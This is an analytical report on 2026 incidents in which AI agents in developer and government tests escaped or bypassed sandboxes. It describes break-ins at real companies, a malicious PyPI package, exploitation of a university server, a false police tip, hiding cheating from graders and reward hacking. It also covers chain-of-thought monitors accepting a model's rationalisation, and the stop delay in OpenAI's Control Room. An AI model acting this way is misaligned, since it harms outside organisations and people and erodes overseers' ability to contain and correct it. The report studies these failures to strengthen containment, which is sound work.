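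It also tested how the models would have behaved with the production harness its customers use and the standing instructions that come with it. In preliminary experiments, this setup reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold.

Both figures are retrospective and come from OpenAI. The first depends on someone acting on the alert, and in June the on-call staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. The second is vague because the report credits the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another. The report also says only that the tendency "can" fall that far, which may describe the best result rather than the usual one.

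Even if the 100-fold figure is right, it may not be enough. By a crude estimate, it would reduce the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and one agent with a working route could have posted it for all the others.

### Tests that were wrongly thought to be sealed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents.

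All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three.

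Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for its fictional target to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One of these firms leaked a credential in the process, and Claude used it to get into the firm's database.

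An unreleased research model was partway through an exercise when its target, a practice machine, shut down on schedule. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that its July search had missed, and found a fourth incident in them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its own target, making the exercise impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to leave the task, but had no way to do so. It then found somebody else's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic had originally dated its earliest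 incident to April, about three months later.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Catching all the known cases is reassuring, but a search designed after those cases may still miss one that looks different.

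Irregular's tests of other developers' models had the same problem. On 29 July it told OpenAI about an exercise in which the name of a fictional target matched a real web address. According to OpenAI (2026), the model broke into the real website through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. It has also reported related incidents involving other developers, and its affected tests included models from Meta and Google.

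One contractor's configuration therefore failed several companies at once. Each could have quickly checked whether the environment could reach the internet before starting a test. Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor Irregular validated every route to the internet or watched the runs live. Misconfigured name lookups led to OpenAI's incident on 20 September, where the environment was also less sealed than staff believed.

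### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, so it believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, and it now thinks that the models showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task).

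The July account relied on what Claude wrote while it worked. For the later account, Anthropic ran experiments on the transcripts. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time, and asked whether each result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that a system was real in about 1% of its actions.

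That comparison alone doesn't prove bias. The copies hadn't been told that everything was simulated, and a person who had been told so would also discount some odd details. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

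A mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the model's stated belief hardly changed its behavior. Only a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original upload, and even then, in 22% of replays, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When the model had an approved command for ending a broken task, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

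Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. These gave weak signs, which the company considers inconclusive, that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The replays have limits too, because they begin partway through a run in which the model has already misbehaved, and a model tends to continue what it has been doing. The replays still undermine the July explanation, and Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

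### Access that testers opened on purpose

In its test of 122 runs, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. It also switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks. The institute assumed that the agents would use the internet for support and attack only its practice networks.

The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

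In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other event, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. Neither step was necessary to complete the exercise.

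These events cast doubt on whether clearer prompts are enough to keep agents within scope. In July, Anthropic had suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The institute's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. It didn't explain how they could use the internet, and the institute considers that omission a possible cause, but it still stated the scope much more clearly than Irregular's exercises did.

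Anthropic's own replays suggest why instructions may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the beginning would have been followed by a lot of other text.

### What Anthropic found outside cyber tests

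Anthropic then extended its review to other tasks with web access and published the first results on 9 October. Most involve what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

During one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, although nobody had asked the model to attack anything, it found a flaw in the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there and finish the calculation.

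Other models submitted forms on live sites. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Mythos 5 twice reached public records that agencies normally charge for. Several models also found a way around limits that Anthropic had placed on their web tools.

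The case that drew the most attention involved Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember somebody who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

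Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anybody, which seems likely. The mistake was to treat a random live webpage as practice material. Some webpages send submissions to people who act on them, and a homicide detective could have spent days looking into a witness who did not exist.

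Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the earlier ones, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also says its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in its tests, but this is again a company's retrospective test on examples it already had.

### Bad sandboxes or badly behaved models

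One reading of these cases is that the sandboxes were badly built. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The connection was already open, so Claude did not have to break out. OpenAI's agents did break out, through an internet-connected service they all shared, after staff had seen them misuse it. Conventional security practice would have caught much of this.

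The other reading is that models no longer stop when they meet a boundary. OpenAI's records support this most strongly. OpenAI reviewed a training run for the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Models in these runs also sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automated graders.

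Anthropic tested the link between training and behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could cheat or had cheated. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, says that the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox and attack other people's infrastructure in simulations. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to a comparable degree. The experiment shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic also investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

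Newer Claude models still sometimes take severely harmful actions in testing. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% is an alarming rate for anything connected to the internet. The January model tried to stop eight times but had no way to end the task. Several of the worst runs began with an impossible task that the agent could not abandon. Developers can fix that without solving any deep problem about how models reason.

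The two readings overlap. OpenAI's proxy might have been an adequate barrier for a model that gave up after a refusal, but it became inadequate as models grew more persistent. A developer therefore can't certify a sandbox once and reuse it for every later model. But containment is supposed to work whatever the model tries to do, so a model's bad behaviour is a poor excuse for a failed sandbox. Where developers meant to isolate the model, the sandbox's weakness explains more than the model's behaviour does.

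Blaming the sandbox explains much less once testers have opened the internet, because little of the sandbox remains. The university case is especially awkward for Anthropic. In September, the company thought the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, it reported that Claude, without being instructed to attack anything, had exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. The harm was far smaller than in the four incidents.

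The incidents also show that developers can't fully rely on reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. But its live blocking tools caught these behaviours reliably in tests. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning depends on models stating their intentions openly, as its research model mostly did.

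### How long the cases went unnoticed

Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents but did not search them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. None of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had noticed anything. Hugging Face is the only outside organisation known to have detected an intrusion on its own, and it could not have known at first that the intruder was a set of AI agents in a test.

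Anthropic found on 28 September that its model had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia, but didn't tell the police until 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

The UK AI Security Institute did much better. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had a reason to watch the traffic because it had opened the connection deliberately. Testers who believe an environment is sealed have no obvious reason to monitor it this way.

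The table shows the time from the start of the activity until somebody recognised it. It includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how long such activity usually goes unnoticed.

| Boundary | Failed assumption | Harm | Who noticed | Days unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package proxy, July | The proxy would only supply packages | Agents took credentials, private data and code from Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
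| Irregular's test of an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | The environment had no internet access | Administrator access to an outsider's machine; one person's private information viewed | Anthropic | Between 182 and 242 |
| Irregular's tests of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | The environments had no internet access | Break-ins at three organisations; a malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic | At least 85 for the earliest |
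| Irregular's test of an OpenAI model | The environment had no internet access | Break-in at a real website | Irregular | Unknown |
| The UK AI Security Institute's practice networks | Agents would use the internet only for support | Misuse of outside accounts; attack code exposed online, with no known effect | The institute | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview's use of a university tool | The model would stop if the tool failed | Unauthorised commands run on the university's server | Anthropic | Unknown |
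| Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions for random webpages | Practising on live pages was harmless | A false homicide tip, which a spam filter caught | Anthropic | 72 |

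## The return to offline training and testing

Most of the 2026 cases began with a connection that somebody had left open or wrongly trusted. Between July and October, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work, restarted most of it under tighter limits, and removed live internet access from much of their training and testing. Neither went fully offline, and they removed it from different kinds of work.

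| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | What continued | When it returns or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet | Work without those tools | Job by job, after review |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | After two weeks; the largest run once OpenAI has more evidence that its models behave as intended |
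| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August |
| After 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools | Work without tools | 1 October |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Customers' use of the web | When Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards are reliable |
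| Before 20 September, announced 23 October | OpenAI | Live internet access for frontier models in training | Outside connections for some monitoring and testing | When better safeguards justify it |

### The summer pauses

OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied only to reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller runs how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Starting with smaller runs is sensible, but a short run can miss behavior that develops later in training.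 The research model in the Hugging Face break-in had probed its surroundings more and more as its training went on.

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. While its cyber tests were stopped, it built a classifier to detect when a model probes its environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

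In training, the same classifier could have taught the model to evade detection, because only detected escape attempts would be stopped. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

Anthropic had stopped training work before for other reasons. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its scores. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because they were multiplying faster than staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed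 environments in use for longer.

Anthropic also changed its guidance on writing test prompts. Testers should now tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false. It was false in Irregular's prompts, and Claude used it to explain away signs that its targets were real.

### The September incident

By September, OpenAI's frontier models were training on an offline web, a stored and indexed copy of web content. OpenAI had misconfigured name lookups in the training sandbox, which left a route to the live internet that it had assumed did not exist, and on 20 September a research model contacted an outside chatbot.

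A reviewer acknowledged the alert within about 15 minutes, but the run went on for nearly two and a half hours. It "did not stop automatically as expected", OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped.

OpenAI then paused work in which its most capable models used tools. It fixed the weaknesses that its own teams of agents had found and restarted frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

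The offline policy was already in force when the September incident happened, and the October announcement made it public. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, describes the model finding a way "outside of this offline world". An offline web is therefore not enough, because the sandbox around the stored pages also has to be sealed. Some press accounts reverse the order of events. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, presents the offline web as a response to the incident and the testing that followed.

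### What the October restrictions cover

Anthropic's restriction of 9 October applies to testing and cuts off live internet access for all the company's internal evaluations. Anthropic had already done this for cyber evaluations and some others it considered high-risk. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and limited what Claude can do with tools such as web fetch, which retrieves pages. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access in its products.

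The announced internet cutoff, as the press reported it, appears to apply to evaluations but not to training. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic widened its review of transcripts to include reinforcement learning environments that can connect to the internet, so at least some of its training had involved live access.

OpenAI restricts internet access for frontier models during training but leaves some outside connections open. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still need such connections. Somebody has to review each of these exceptions, like an entry on an allowlist.

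### How an offline web works

Suppose an agent in training has to find out when a museum opens and book two tickets. On the live web, it would search for the museum, read its website and fill in a booking form. An offline web needs a substitute for each step.

The developer first runs a crawler, a program that visits public pages and saves their text, images and code. Another program builds an index of which pages contain which words. Inside the sealed network, the agent uses what looks like an ordinary search engine, but it searches this index. When the agent follows a link, an internal server sends the saved copy of the page. If the crawler didn't save that page, the agent gets an error.

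OpenAI describes its collection of saved web pages as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". Saved pages are enough for finding a museum's opening hours, but not for buying tickets. A crawler can save the page with the booking button, but it can't copy the program on the museum's server that takes the booking. The developer has to write a working imitation of that program, fill it with invented tickets and customers, and reset it after each attempt. OpenAI says its models can learn to browse, search and use applications in the offline world.

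Stored pages have advantages for research as well as safety. Every model gets the same material, so a higher score can't come from a website having changed between tests. The developer can also remove pages that give away a test's answers.

The main difficulty is with pages that a website creates on request. A public database with five menus of 20 choices each can produce 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, different results. A crawler will save a few of them at most, so the developer has to copy the whole database and the program that searches it. Serious research often depends on such sites, and Anthropic has said that complex web research is hard to simulate. The university's analysis tool that Claude Mythos Preview broke into is an example. An offline web would have protected the university's server, but Claude couldn't have done the calculation as intended without a working copy of the tool.

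An incomplete offline web also creates impossible tasks, and several of the worst incidents began with one. When the practice copy of a government form was unavailable, one Claude model submitted the real form. An agent in a sealed network can't reach the real form, but a persistent one may start probing the network's restrictions instead. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that its challenges can be solved. The same check makes sense for every task on an offline web, and it would have to be repeated whenever the stored pages change.

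Training on an imitation of the web may also lead a model to mistake the real web for a copy. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that real systems were simulated. A model that has only seen a practice web would have more reason to make this mistake when a customer connects it to the real one. Developers could test for this by checking whether a model is less careful on pages it believes are copies.

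### Stronger barriers and faster alerts

OpenAI still found weaknesses when it tested its research environments, and it has since fixed many of them. According to a statement quoted in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, the company now requires the limits on an agent to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them. This is much stricter than the standard for the package proxy, which was safe only if agents used it as intended.

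The sandboxes still contain browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but an agent can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. Restricting communication matters offline too, as the message board on the package proxy showed.

To check that the barriers hold, OpenAI has set aside computing power for continuous red-teaming, in which it attacks its own systems to find their faults. The first campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The attacks need repeating because researchers keep changing the environments, and any change may open a gap. Red-teaming is also limited by the abilities of today's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that stronger ones may discover weaknesses it doesn't know about.

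The company has also extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The classifiers could catch a model that doesn't write down its intentions, which a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning might miss. It is uncertain how well this works, and Anthropic's attempts to read Mythos 5's internal state after the PyPI incident were inconclusive.

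OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, one of the measures it announced in August, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The target applies to raising an alert, not to ending a run. In September the alert reached a reviewer in half that time, but the model continued for more than two hours.

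### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a system for stopping a run once somebody has decided to. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how the system, called Control Room, works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test. If the model will act as an agent, the job needs an approved safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough to proceed.
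2. The job's software gets a unique number from Control Room.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. When a stop order arrives, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order. To handle the volume of requests, the engines reuse recent permissions for a short time instead of requesting new ones every time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

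The design deliberately does not rely on the job to stop itself. Researchers write their own job software and change it often, so a stop function there might be missing or broken. There are fewer inference engines, and they are much more alike, so they are a better place for a control that has to work every time.

Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, since a researcher in a hurry might start one directly.

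The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. If an alert takes 30 minutes and a tired engineer spends another hour deciding, the agent has already had an hour and a half to act. The Insider reports that a monitor can also order a stop itself, which removes the wait for a person. That would have helped in September if the monitor's confidence had been high enough to trigger a stop.

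CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other software may keep running after the model is stopped. If an agent had already launched a program that sends requests to someone's server, that program could presumably continue until another control blocked it.

OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has ended jobs and how many of those were false alarms. Ending a large run is expensive, so if false alarms are frequent, researchers will press for a higher threshold, and the control will gradually weaken even though the software still works as designed.

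### The dispute over connected test sandboxes

Some security specialists think it is a mistake to cut every test off from the internet. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes a proposal to give test sandboxes controlled internet access. This would reverse a generation of practice in malware research, where researchers have kept sandboxes isolated so that a sample can't infect other people's computers.

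Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that tests of a model's abilities must match the real threat as closely as possible. His company makes its money running such tests, which gives him relevant experience but also an interest in how they are done. Irregular's misconfigured test environments let models reach real organisations, and those failures might look less serious if connected tests became normal.

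Lahav's argument still needs an answer, because a criminal's agent would have internet access. If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and the outsiders who were protected during testing may be harmed after release.

How much a test loses by running offline depends on what it needs from the internet. Testers can copy software tools and documentation into the sandbox beforehand, and the practice targets are artificial in any case. The behaviour of real defenders and the oddities of real networks are much harder to copy, but testing on real networks would involve people who haven't agreed to take part. Testers could ask companies to volunteer, as some already do when they invite outside hackers to look for flaws. They could also treat the score from an offline test as a minimum, and choose safeguards for a model somewhat more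 capable than it appeared in the test.

Federico Charosky, the founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says it is too late to return to isolated testing because models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anybody intended it. He is right that this has happened, but accidental exposure is a reason to check that test environments are isolated, and it doesn't show that deliberate exposure is safe. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warns that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, the known incidents understate the harm from internet-connected tests.

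Anthropic's rules for outside testers are a reasonable compromise. By default, a cyber test of a model with reduced safeguards runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The UK AI Security Institute's connected test probably would not have met this condition, since its staff took three days to notice what the agents were doing.

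The argument for some live testing is stronger for ordinary browsing than for cyberattacks. Developers usually compare models on public web-search tests, which run on the live internet by default, so a company that drops them loses a common way to compare its models with others. More importantly, customers' agents still use the live web, so a model trained and tested entirely offline will first encounter real websites when a customer uses it. It would be safer to run a small trial before release, with the product's safeguards switched on and on sites whose owners have agreed.

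### What would justify loosening again

OpenAI says only that the offline rule will stay until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget also reports this condition, without any measure of what would satisfy it. The company attributes the rule to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure. It can improve the first two itself, but it has little control over the security of other people's servers. Press reports on Control Room in November mention no return to live access.

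Under Anthropic's more specific condition, the restriction lasts until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch the behaviours it found. ANI reports that the measures blocked the few known cases, but that isn't enough to show they are reliable. If a classifier blocked all 20 of 20 independent attempts, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. The attempts should also include behaviour that the designers hadn't seen, because a future model may not repeat the old cases.

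Better-behaved models would be another reason to loosen the limits, but the evidence that models are behaving better is mixed. In Anthropic's Siren evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 engaged in misuse in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and later models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and the rates depend on which scenarios it chose. Misuse should be less common in everyday work if the scenarios strongly invite it, though a model that recognises them as tests could behave worse elsewhere.

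Even a low rate of misuse matters when a developer runs a model many times. According to ITmedia, Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. At 0.6%, 1,000 runs would produce about six cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's results for OpenAI's models suggest the opposite. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

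The newer model went out of scope more than four times as often as the older one in the same simulation, so a developer can't count on each new model being safer to connect than the last. No real system was at risk, and the released version of Astra has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would see. The figures also can't be compared with Siren's, because the tests differ.

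OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after staff saw new kinds of failure while using it. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The company presents this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from their use.

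Restoring limited access first is a sensible precedent for internet access, but the timing of OpenAI's post shows why it isn't enough. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had learned from one set of failures while missing another in a different part of its research.

OpenAI could use the safety cases it already requires to make its condition for restoring live access much clearer. Each case should first show that the work can't be done nearly as well offline, for example by comparing two otherwise similar models, one trained offline and one with live access. It should also state how many hidden escape attempts the monitors caught, how long each run continued afterwards, which sites the model may contact, and what the owners of those sites have agreed to. Letting a model fetch pages from a few consenting sites would require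 much less evidence than letting it submit forms anywhere on the web.

Any permission should lapse when a more capable model starts training, unless somebody justifies it again for that model. Otherwise access granted to a model that rarely misbehaves could pass unnoticed to one that behaves like the early version of Astra.

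## Company policies, official guidance and outside checks

Access can expire on schedule only if somebody is responsible for removing it. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Legislation now refers to these frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, so their wording also matters outside the companies. But the companies wrote them mainly to address model theft and misuse by customers, rather than containment.

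### What the companies' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and all 12 cover safeguards for released models. The nine elements it compares don't include containment of the model itself. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI name misalignment or loss of control among the dangers they cover.

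Under most of the frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and applies stricter safeguards once the model crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards against that threat during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

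One provision at the High level comes close to containment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), a High rating in cybersecurity also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against a misaligned model before using it on a large scale inside the company. The examples include mandatory human approval and a second model that monitors the agent's actions. These are only examples, so OpenAI could probably comply without cutting any of the model's network connections.

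Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute called the company's plan for controlling misaligned models an early sketch without technical details. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve the response, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025).

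Under Anthropic's older policy, once a model could fully do a junior AI researcher's job, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 weakened the promise to pause. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes how the new version relies on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, with executive approval and external review. Publishing a risk report that describes a sandbox in detail doesn't oblige anyone to keep the sandbox closed.

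The public documents give even less information about exceptions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used frameworks, other company publications and laws to reconstruct how a typical developer controls its internal agents, then looked for missing parts. They found plenty about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but no named person or body that writes the access rules a sandbox enforces or has the authority to pause or restrict a model. One named role could extend a model's use before an audit, but no equivalent role could reduce it.

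Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that code reviewers judge each change separately. If nobody owns the access policy, nobody is responsible for checking the combined effect of 50 reasonable exceptions, which is how limits gradually loosen. These gaps are in public documents about a generic company, and a real developer may well have an owner for each rule without having named them publicly.

### RAND's levels and the limits of guarding weights

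The standard for protecting model weights from theft is much more precise. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the second professional criminals looking for an easy target, and the third crime syndicates and dishonest insiders. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should stop those states' top-priority operations.

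For the fifth level, which RAND considered out of reach at the time, the report recommended completely isolated networks for training and research. It also recommended physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and hardware that returns a model's answers without exposing the weights.

The model's answers have to leave that hardware for the model to be useful, and an agent's tool calls leave by the same route. A developer could therefore guard the weights to the highest standard and still run its agents' sandboxes on a separate network with internet access.

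A cap on outgoing data hinders the theft of a model's weights much more than it restricts an agent. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy them out. Under the same cap, an agent whose commands average one kilobyte could send a million of them every day. The isolated training network would contain an agent, but only if the agent's tools also ran inside it.

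### The Guidelight scores

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, scored OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta on what they had published about containing a model that tries to escape human control. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta came last, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report.

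Guidelight scored companies on six priority practices from its own standard. These included logging and monitoring the systems' internal activity, suspending work when reports of bad behaviour increase, and having independent parties check the arrangements. Guidelight looked only at public material, so a low score means that outsiders can't verify a company's plan. The company may have a good plan that it hasn't published.

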